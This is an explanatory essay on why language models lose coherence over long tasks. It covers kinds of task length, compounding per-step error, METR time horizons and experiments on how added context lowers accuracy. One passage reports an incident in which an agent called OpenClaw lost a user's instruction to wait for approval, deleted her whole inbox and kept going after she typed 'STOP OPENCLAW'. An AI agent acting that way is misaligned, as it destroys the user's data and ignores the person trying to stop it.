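# Why language models lose coherence over long tasks, and why short tests are used to measure their reasoning

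## Three kinds of length and what task coherence means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, and the strongest do some of this at a level few people reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. It also calls their abilities "jagged", because simple errors can still derail the models partway through a project with many steps.

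*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, starts from the same contrast. A model solves in one go a problem that would have counted as a research contribution a few years ago. Then, on a software job that takes several hours, it loses track of an earlier decision, announces that a half-finished repair is complete, or drifts away from its goal. Most steps in such a job are far easier than an Olympiad problem, so difficulty in the ordinary sense cannot explain these failures. The length of the job plays some part, but "length" can mean several things, and they may cause failures in different ways.

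### What a model works from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To produce one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including the user's question, any instructions that a developer placed before it, documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) traces the growth of these windows from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024. Apart from the context, the model has only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers inside it that normally stay fixed while people use it. It therefore has no record of a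 user's budget, for example, unless the budget is in the context.

Attention is the mechanism that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. The model scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. In "Mira closed the drawer and locked it", a large weight on "drawer" helps the model work out what "it" means. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives n² pairs for n tokens (about half that in models where a token draws only on the ones before it), and Lee estimates that a session ten times as long takes about a hundred times the computation. Attention lets the model draw on any token in the window, but it does not guarantee that the right one gets a large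 weight when it is needed.

A model can also write out its working before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to produce it at length. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, the model can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the answer is 408. The intermediate results, including any mistakes, are then in the context, where the model can attend to them.

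An agent is a model that pursues a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading their results. The model itself only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, detects tool requests in that text, carries them out, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. The harness also controls what stays in the context, which matters once a job outgrows the window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the agent summarises its record so far, or selects parts of it, and the harness sends the model only this shorter version in later steps. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives 95% of the permitted context as a typical trigger, and attributes the need for compaction to the model's limited input, since the agent's storage could hold far more.

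### Task coherence

Task coherence is the degree to which a model's steps keep serving the same task and stay consistent with its instructions, the facts it has and its earlier results. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the actions must agree with "a single evolving representation of the goal". A transcript shows only the steps, not this representation, so an observer has to judge coherence by comparing each step with what came before it. Coherence is different from success, because an agent can fail by consistently following a bad plan or reach the right answer by chance after drifting from the task.

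Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, use the task of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. They count eight actions as the minimum, from the search through the price filter to the checkout. Suppose an agent takes sixty. It opens review pages, compares battery life, gets stuck at a login form, recovers, looks up a newer model, and buys that one for $240. Each step follows sensibly from the one before. In a new conversation the same model could easily determine that $240 is more than $200, but here the limit given at the start no longer affected what it bought. Either the limit was still in the context but had too little influence on the agent's choice, or a compaction had removed it, in which case no improvement in attention would have helped.

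In February 2026, compaction caused an agent to lose a user's instruction, according to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. She had told OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she wrote that this had worked on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost the instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. It also kept going after she typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", which the loss of the original instruction does not explain by itself.

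A rule about conduct disappeared from Yue's context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests why such rules are fragile. An agent that has lost its description of what to build can recover much of it from the files it has already made, but those files do not show how the user wanted it to behave.

### Three ways to lengthen one problem

Suppose a rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. If we start with 27 and apply the rule twice, 27 is odd, so it becomes 82, and 82 is even, so it becomes 41.

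If that question appears in the middle of a 75,000-word novel, the answer is still 41 and still takes two steps to reach, but the model receives about 100,000 tokens instead of about 35. Input length counts all of these tokens, whether or not the problem needs them.

If we take the novel away again and change "twice" to "twenty times", the text is hardly any longer, but there are now twenty steps. They have to be done in order, because the choice between halving and tripling depends on the number that the previous step produced. The result is 274, and a mistake at the third step would very probably make it wrong. Reasoning depth is the number of steps that must be done in order because each uses the result of the one before. It can be smaller than the total amount of work. Adding sixteen prices takes fifteen additions, but if we add the prices in pairs, then add those sums in pairs until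 one total is left, no chain of dependent additions is longer than four. Depth therefore depends on the best available method as well as on the wording, so test designers have to look out for shortcuts. For the halve-or-triple rule, mathematicians know no general formula that gives the twentieth value directly.

The third kind of length is run length, the number of turns or actions in one continuous attempt. Suppose we ask a hundred versions of the "twice" question in one conversation, each with a new starting number, and wait for each answer before asking the next. No question depends on another, and each still has a depth of two, but the run length grows with every turn. The input grows too. By the hundredth question, the context holds the ninety-nine earlier questions and their answers, perhaps 4,000 tokens in all. Unlike the novel, this context includes text the model wrote, along with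 any mistakes it made.

| Version of the problem | Input length | Reasoning depth | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | about 35 tokens | 2 | 1 turn |
| Inside a novel | about 100,000 tokens | 2 | 1 turn |
| "Twenty times" | about 35 tokens | 20 | 1 turn |
| A hundred questions | rises to about 4,000 tokens | 2 for each question | 100 turns |

A small change in wording can turn one kind of length into another. If every question after the first began with "Start with your previous answer", the hundred turns would form a single chain two hundred steps deep. *R-Horizon* (2025) stresses the difference between linked and independent questions, and criticises earlier tests that only string independent ones together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines task length as the number of steps, which in its set-up is the number of turns times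 the steps per turn. By that measure, a hundred turns of two steps are as long as one turn of two hundred steps, although the model can report a result a hundred times in the first case and only once in the second.

Run length describes an attempt rather than the task itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that takes fifty actions because it keeps failing at the same simple sub-task is not solving a long problem. They therefore measure a task by its intrinsic horizon, H*, the fewest effective actions that would complete it, which is eight in the headphone example. They increase H* in two ways. Depth extension inserts further steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as an extra permission check before changing a file. Breadth extension joins k independent tasks into one job whose horizon is H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₖ + ε, where ε is the number of extra actions needed to switch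 between the tasks and check that one has not interfered with another.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three terms that are often blurred in common usage. Horizon describes the task, context length describes the model, and long-term memory describes the system as a whole. A model with a small context window can get through a thousand-step job if its harness summarises aggressively. Even a model with an enormous window may retain nothing from one session to the next.

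### Why a falling score does not name its cause

Outside invented arithmetic problems, the three kinds of length usually increase together. An agent fixing a bug in a large program reads one file after another, which adds input. It traces a wrong value back through a chain of functions, which adds depth. It edits the code, runs the tests and edits again, which lengthens the run, and each test report also adds input. More obscure bugs tend to require more of all three. When agents fix fewer of the obscure bugs, the success rate alone doesn't show which kind of length was responsible.

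Carefully built tests have the same problem. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes a test of logical deduction in Prolog, a programming language for stating facts and rules. Its contexts contain only statements that the proof uses. This keeps out irrelevant text, but a deeper proof then always comes with a longer context, and the two correlate at r = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A graph of accuracy against proof depth would therefore look much like a graph of accuracy against context length. To separate the two, the test also asks easier questions about the same context. Alongside a query that takes four steps, it includes others that take three, two and one. Depth then varies while the text stays the same, and the correlation nearly disappears (r = 0.0003).

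More often researchers vary only the amount of text. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) observes that existing evaluations usually give models the same tasks at several input lengths and treat the token count as the main measure of difficulty. This shows how scores change with length, but not what else makes a long text hard. Reasoning depth is one candidate. The paper adds two more, the scope of the evidence (roughly, how much of the text the answer requires) and its dispersion (how widely the relevant passages are scattered).

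### Retrieval, planning and execution

The kinds of length describe what a task demands. To describe how a model fails, we also need names for what it has to do. Retrieval is finding the relevant passage in the context and reproducing it. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They treat knowledge, meaning information about the steps and how to combine them, as a separate requirement.

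Their example is an agent that books a flight. It plans to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. To execute the plan, it repeatedly retrieves a piece of information and composes it with the results so far. Suppose the cheapest flight so far costs $295, and the next one costs $320 with a $40 voucher. The agent has to find the $320 in the search results, subtract $40, compare $280 with $295, and carry the $280 forward. You can't tell from a wrong booking whether the agent copied the fare from the line above, left the baggage fee out of its plan, or had the right plan and figures but left out the voucher on the eleventh flight.

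This distinction matters in a dispute about reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) took such models' eventual failure as tasks get longer as a sign that their thinking is an illusion. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before they slip, so they evidently have the plan but fail to keep executing it. That is a good reply to the claim that the models never grasped the task. It does not settle whether reliable execution should count as part of reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues themselves define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning the steps and executing them.

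The definitions don't imply that each kind of length affects a different operation, with irrelevant text hurting retrieval, depth hurting planning and long runs hurting execution. Surrounding a question with a novel might disturb the model's arithmetic even after it has found the question. Twenty rounds of halving and tripling require no planning, because the question gives the steps.

A model can solve a problem presented by itself but fail the same problem within a long task. How much of this drop in performance comes from the additional text, how much from the dependent steps, and how much from the model's own earlier output? And what can we learn about the drop from a short probe, a test item with as little text as possible and a known reasoning depth, when it leaves out most of what makes the task long?

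## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose a model applies the halve-or-triple rule correctly 99 times out of 100. The probability that it gets the first number right is 0.99, the first two 0.99 × 0.99, and all twenty 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Over a hundred steps, the probability falls to 0.37. The model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. This is the simplest explanation of why long tasks fail, and it doesn't depend on distracting text or forgotten instructions.

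### One formula, two conclusions

Step accuracy, p, is the share of single steps a model gets right, with each step judged from the state just before it. To predict success on whole tasks, Sinha and colleagues simplify by assuming that step accuracy stays the same throughout, whatever happened at earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error makes the final result wrong. The probability of completing n steps correctly is then pⁿ.

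Horizon length, Hₛ, is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate s. If we set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, we get H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

Hₛ = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). This is its 50% horizon. At 99.9% accuracy, the horizon is about 693 steps. When accuracy is close to 100%, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can go about ten times as far. Requiring a higher chance of success shortens the horizon considerably. For the model with 99% step accuracy, it falls to 22 steps at 80% success and one step at 99%.

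In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this kind of reasoning to argue that models which write one token at a time will inevitably go wrong. If each token has a fixed chance of making the answer unacceptable, the chance that the answer is still acceptable falls exponentially as it gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues conclude from the same formula that the length of tasks a model can do can keep growing exponentially even as its gains on short tasks shrink. Doubling the 50% horizon from one step to two requires step accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, but doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires a rise only from 98.9% to 99.5%. A test made of single steps would barely register the second improvement, and someone watching its scores might conclude that progress had stalled, even though the model could now do jobs twice as long.

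LeCun's argument holds the per-step accuracy p fixed and lets the number of steps n grow, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate for the whole task fixed and let p rise. Which argument applies depends on whether training can keep lowering the error rate, and the algebra doesn't settle that. The length of task that models can do reliably has a limit only if the error rate stops falling at some point. Much also depends on whether a model can correct its mistakes, since it sometimes notices a wrong intermediate result a few lines after writing it.

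### Repair and voting

Suppose the model catches and corrects a share r of its errors before the next step uses them. An uncorrected error now needs two things to happen, a mistake with probability 1 − p and a missed catch with probability 1 − r. The effective step accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this comes to 0.999, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching half of the errors would double the horizon. Better checking can substitute for more accurate steps, which weakens LeCun's argument considerably, because a model whose error rate stays at 1% could still complete long tasks if it caught most of its errors.

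The formula leaves out false alarms. If the check also spoils a share f of the correct steps, the effective accuracy becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. A checker that catches nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in a hundred lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.9891. When most steps are already right, a checker helps only if it rarely spoils them.

Majority voting can catch errors even when the right answer is unknown. If three independent attempts at a step are each 99% accurate, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail, which happens about three times in ten thousand. At that rate, the chance of completing a task without an error falls to 50% after roughly 2,300 steps.

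Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require at least 1,048,575 moves. By the simple formula, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues split the job into single moves, chose each move by a vote among answers, and completed the sequence without an error.

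Majority voting could let ordinary models complete a task of about a million moves. If a model gave seven independent answers for each move, each with a 99% chance of being correct (an illustration, not the procedure actually used), the majority would be wrong about once in 2.9 million moves. The chance of completing the whole task without an error would be about 70%.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A known rule determines the next move from the current position, so each call to the model can start without the history. Answers are also easy to compare, because two answers agree only if they name the same move. In a software project, by contrast, later steps depend on decisions scattered through the record, and two sound designs may share no lines of code. Voting also requires the errors to be at least partly independent. If a model misreads a certain position in the same way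 every time, seven copies will vote for the same wrong move. The experiment shows that language models can take part in very long error-free processes, but it doesn't measure the horizon length of a single model working alone.

### METR's time horizons and the half-life

Few real jobs divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may finish tasks of that length in ten minutes.

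Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks from three sets, obtains human completion times for them, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. Success is 80% where (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

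In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success halves each time the task grows by h, the 50% horizon, so h is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

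If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the half-life account implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But other models' 80% horizons were also shorter than the account implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's account implies they should be about three times shorter.

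Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, departs further from the constant-risk prediction. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, so under a constant risk its 80% horizon should have been over 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon was about 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% figure is a lower bound because METR had too few tasks that such a model fails, and a higher true value would widen the gap. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had described the same shortage for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

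METR reads both horizons from a single curve with two parameters, so we should be careful about treating them as separate measurements. METR (2026) warns that better results on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on three-hour tasks. Still, the low ratio means that the fitted curve is flatter than a constant risk would produce, and this needs an explanation.

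### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for a model and half are hard. Its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is 130 hours on the easy tasks and 4.5 hours on the hard ones. These numbers are invented, chosen so that the average success rate gives roughly the same horizons as Claude Mythos Preview's.

| Human time for the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | A single half-life of 16 hours |
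|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 06 min | 98% | 62% | 80% | 87% |
| 16 h | 92% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 h | 77% | under 1% | 39% | 13% |

The average success rate drops quickly at first because of the hard tasks, and by 16 hours the model fails nearly all of them. After that, most of its successes are on easy tasks, where the success rate declines slowly, so the average curve flattens out. Someone who saw only the average might infer that the model becomes more reliable as it works, although its risk of failure stays constant during each task.

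Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. He nevertheless changed his mind about constant risk in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how risk changes during a task. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means falling risk. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and about 0.6 for most, compared with 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk systematically declines as an agent proceeds.

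The data do not support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk can produce the same curve. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a mixture can exactly reproduce the curve METR uses whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview meets this condition, with a ratio of at most 0.19. Zhao also shows that tasks on which the risk rises could produce the curve, if they differ enough in difficulty.

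Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant, an agent is as likely to finish a two-hour task twice as to finish a four-hour task of the same kind once, because both expose it to four hours of risk. This remains true when we average over easy and hard tasks. The probability that two runs both succeed, plotted against task length, should therefore match the single-run curve shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. If risk falls during a task, the agent is more likely to finish the four-hour task than two separate two-hour ones, and the curves lie more than one doubling apart. If risk rises, they lie less than one doubling apart.

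METR's run data did not clearly show a gap larger than one doubling for any model. When Zhao paired runs from different batches, the gap was smaller for all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, which points to rising risk. The second release is less clear. Nine of ten strong models showed a smaller gap in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones. Even if both assumptions hold, a small gap could mean that tasks get harder for the agent faster than the time people need increases, with no change in risk as the agent proceeds. The analysis therefore removes the evidence for falling risk but provides only tentative evidence that risk rises.

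Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available data about equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. The choice of curve therefore matters for short tasks that an agent should almost never fail, even though the two curves can be similar in the middle of the range.

### When the number of steps is under control

Researchers need one kind of task in several lengths to separate the risk of error within a task from differences between tasks. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes three such families, with depths from 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model tracks objects on a 3 × 3 grid while instructions rotate, shift and swap them. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents,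 where each new tie can imply others, and must give the final relationship between two of them. Five models each attempted forty problems at each depth in each family, making 6,000 attempts in all.

Chapra and colleagues fitted pⁿ to the results. On the grid and variable tasks, the three strongest models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model) had fitted step accuracies between 0.92 and 0.99. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, had fitted step accuracies between 0.63 and 0.77 and failed almost every problem longer than ten steps.

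The formula works best for Claude on the variables. Its fitted step accuracy of 0.987 implies 52% success at fifty steps, and Claude scored 55%. The formula works less well on the grid, although Chapra and colleagues report that it explains over 90% of the variation in both families. Claude's fitted accuracy there was 0.929, which implies 48% success at ten steps and 3% at fifty, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. These percentages are rough because each depth had forty problems, but a mixture of easier and harder problems would also produce a quick drop followed by a long tail, and some sequences of grid moves may well be easier to follow than others.

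In the third family, the models did poorly even on the shortest problems, which had five steps. Claude, the best of the five models, solved 35% of these and 5% of the ten-step problems. Together, the models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Claude's fitted 50% horizon of 4.7 steps is an extrapolation, because it is shorter than any problem in the test.

The collapse may be partly because each step here involves far more work. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a single new alliance can change the relations within many of them. If a step needed 45 separate judgements, each 99% accurate, the whole step would be right about 64% of the time (0.99⁴⁵). A wrong judgement also leads to more errors, because the model infers further ties from it. A model's step accuracy therefore depends on the task and on how much work the test's designer puts into one step.

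In 14.5% of the correct answers across the benchmark, the model's written working had departed from the true sequence at some point, which complicates the "no repair" assumption. Chapra and colleagues checked twenty such cases from the third family and found no valid alternative route, so they regard these answers as lucky guesses. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are well behind the models of late 2026, so the step accuracies are out of date. But the comparison between families still shows how much the same model's horizon can vary with the kind of step.

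A stronger claim, that agents in general degrade geometrically, circulated in September 2026. It comes from Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of nine older models on four synthetic tasks. A geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and Mittal calls this result a law.

The measured success rates do not fit a constant risk of error per step. Under a constant risk, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. On the task where models had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so it should have succeeded about 76% of the time at sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Mittal also takes an average step accuracy of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The published projections fall only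 to 24% at a hundred steps, so they look more like an average over tasks of very different difficulty than a power of 0.61.

In Mittal's own measurements, p was not constant either. Average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Sinha and colleagues also found a decline, on a task that required the same simple operation at every turn. When accuracy falls during a run, pⁿ calculated from the first few steps will overestimate how far a model can get.

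## How added text lowers accuracy on an unchanged problem

A model's context grows with every step of a long run, so later steps may go wrong simply because the context is longer. Researchers can test this without a long run by taking a problem that a model usually solves, adding text that leaves the answer unchanged, and comparing the scores. The halve-or-triple question inside a novel is one such test.

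### The first measurements

In an influential early experiment, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave each model a question and a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the set. With twenty passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 53.8% when it came tenth. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth. The amount of text was the same in all three positions, so the differences between them came from the passage's position.

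*Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), by Mosh Levy, Alon Jacoby and Yoav Goldberg, tested models on true-or-false questions that each depended on two statements surrounded by irrelevant text. Average accuracy across five models fell from 92% to 68% as the input grew to 3,000 tokens, which was far below the maximum input length the models accepted.

In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, tested eighteen models, including members of the GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Its report, *Context Rot*, by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber, has the same title as Lee's article. All eighteen models became less reliable as the input grew. In one experiment, the models answered questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. They did considerably better when given only the relevant text, about 300 tokens, than when given the full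 record of about 113,000.

In each of these experiments, a model could fail at retrieval, meaning that it didn't find the relevant text. It could also find the text and then use it badly, which would mean that a long input interferes with reasoning.

### Reciting a problem and failing to solve it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of input length from failures to retrieve information. They split each problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it, then put the evidence first, filler in the middle and the question last. This made retrieval easy because the evidence was in one piece at the start of the input, where the models Liu tested had found information most often.

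The experiments used four kinds of problem. In the simplest, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables, and the model had to add three of them. The others came from well-known tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). For the school mathematics, the evidence included worked steps as well as the problem, so the model had less to work out than usual. The filler was essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

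To check retrieval, Du and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly, both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would get 25%. With the same amount of filler, Mistral could still recite 99% of the variable lists, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%.

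Du and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval. These are percentage points, and retrieval was not perfect in the case with the 85-point drop. In that case, Llama's accuracy on sums fell from 96% to 11%, but its exact recitation also fell, from 100% to 83%. In the cases where recitation got no worse, accuracy fell by 13.9 to 34.8 points. Even the 34.8-point drop reduced Mistral's score on the programming tasks to zero.

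Even a flawless recitation doesn't establish "perfect retrieval" during problem solving, because the models recited the evidence in one run and solved the problem in another, where nobody asked them to recite. Copying is also an easy way to retrieve, since each copied word helps the model find the next one. To add three variables, the model has to pick three values out of a list 30,000 tokens back, perhaps without writing the list out first. Some of the lost accuracy could still come from retrieval that fails while the model is solving the problem.

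### Blank space, hidden filler and distance

The content of essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces. In one example, the prompt states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. When the question comes straight after these conditions, the model correctly answers that x3 is 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it copies out all the conditions and works out that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and cannot answer.

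They then masked the filler, excluding it from the attention calculation. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short problem, but the question's position number was still thousands of places after the evidence's. In a separate variation, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler compared with none.

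| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces in front of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
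| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Spaces lowered accuracy less than essays did in every row, so the content of the filler matters. But spaces still caused between a third and nine tenths of the loss that essays did, even though they have no content to distract the model.

Masking removes the filler from the calculation altogether, yet in five of the eight rows the model did worse with masking than with spaces. Attention to the filler can't have caused these losses. Only the gap in position numbers remained from the long input.

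The distance between the evidence and the question also explains only part of the loss. Moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20, so distance seems to account for more than half of it. On the multiple-choice questions, the move made almost no difference (20.2 points against 19.4). Du and colleagues conclude that the length of the input is a cause in its own right. The experiments fit at least two mechanisms, one that depends on how far apart the evidence and question are and one that depends on how much else is in the context.

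Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. With no filler, Mistral scored 70.6% on the school mathematics in one experiment and 64.2% in another. 30,000 tokens is close to Mistral's stated limit of 32,000, but less than a quarter of Llama's.

### Stronger models lost much less

Two small models lost the most accuracy. Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with spaces as filler, and the results for two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were quite different. With 30,000 spaces, both still got every sum right, and their scores on the other three tasks changed by between −7.0 and +6.2 points. The 6.2-point gain was Gemini's on school mathematics. On programming, Gemini lost 11 points with 7,500 spaces but had recovered most of them at 15,000, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy falling steadily as length increases.

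The third commercial model was a Claude Sonnet (3.7 according to the text, 3.5 according to the table). It lost 6 points on school mathematics but 67.6 on the multiple-choice questions, falling to 14.6%, well below chance. The required answer was only the number of the chosen option, so the most likely explanation is that Claude often stopped answering in that form. Its results for the sums and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. The figures probably belong to the programming task, because every other score on the sums is a whole percentage and these are not, but it is safer to use neither row.

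Du and colleagues did not measure retrieval for the commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini, because these sometimes refused to recite from a long input. Added whitespace did limited harm to these models, but we don't know whether the harm came from retrieval. The experiments show that length can damage reasoning even when a model can recite the problem. However, all five models tested are several generations old, so we can't estimate from these results how much length damages reasoning in the models of late 2026.

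Du and colleagues reduced the loss for Mistral, a small model, by having it recite the evidence and then giving it a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, its accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler, it rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a little of the benefit came from reciting rather than from the shorter input. The same method raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to four points on a benchmark that involved answering questions from a set of documents. On one of the two tasks, the gain was already about two points at the shortest length. The method depends on the model reciting accurately and identifying the relevant text before it starts on the problem.

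### Why more text might do harm

One proposed cause lies in softmax, the function that turns attention's relevance scores into weights. If token i has score sᵢ, its weight is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens the model can attend to, so every additional token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose the one relevant token has a score of 8 and each filler token has a score of 0. Exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1. With 1,000 filler tokens, the relevant token gets 2,981 / 3,981, or 75% of the weight. With 30,000 filler tokens, each still scoring 0, it gets 9%.

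This effect is known as attention dilution. Petar Veličković and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. The model can compensate by scoring the relevant token higher. In the example, raising its score from 8 to 11.4 would restore the 75%. The increase is small because the required score grows only with the logarithm of the length. A model can therefore overcome dilution at a hundred thousand tokens, but it must have learned to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply than a short input requires. Real models also have many attention calculations in each of many layers, and some may keep their weight on the relevant text even when others spread it widely.

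The results with spaces placed before both the evidence and the question fit this explanation. The evidence and question were as close together as in the short problem, but the softmax still included the spaces, and accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points. However, training data almost never contains 30,000 spaces in a row, so some of the drop may come from how unusual the input was.

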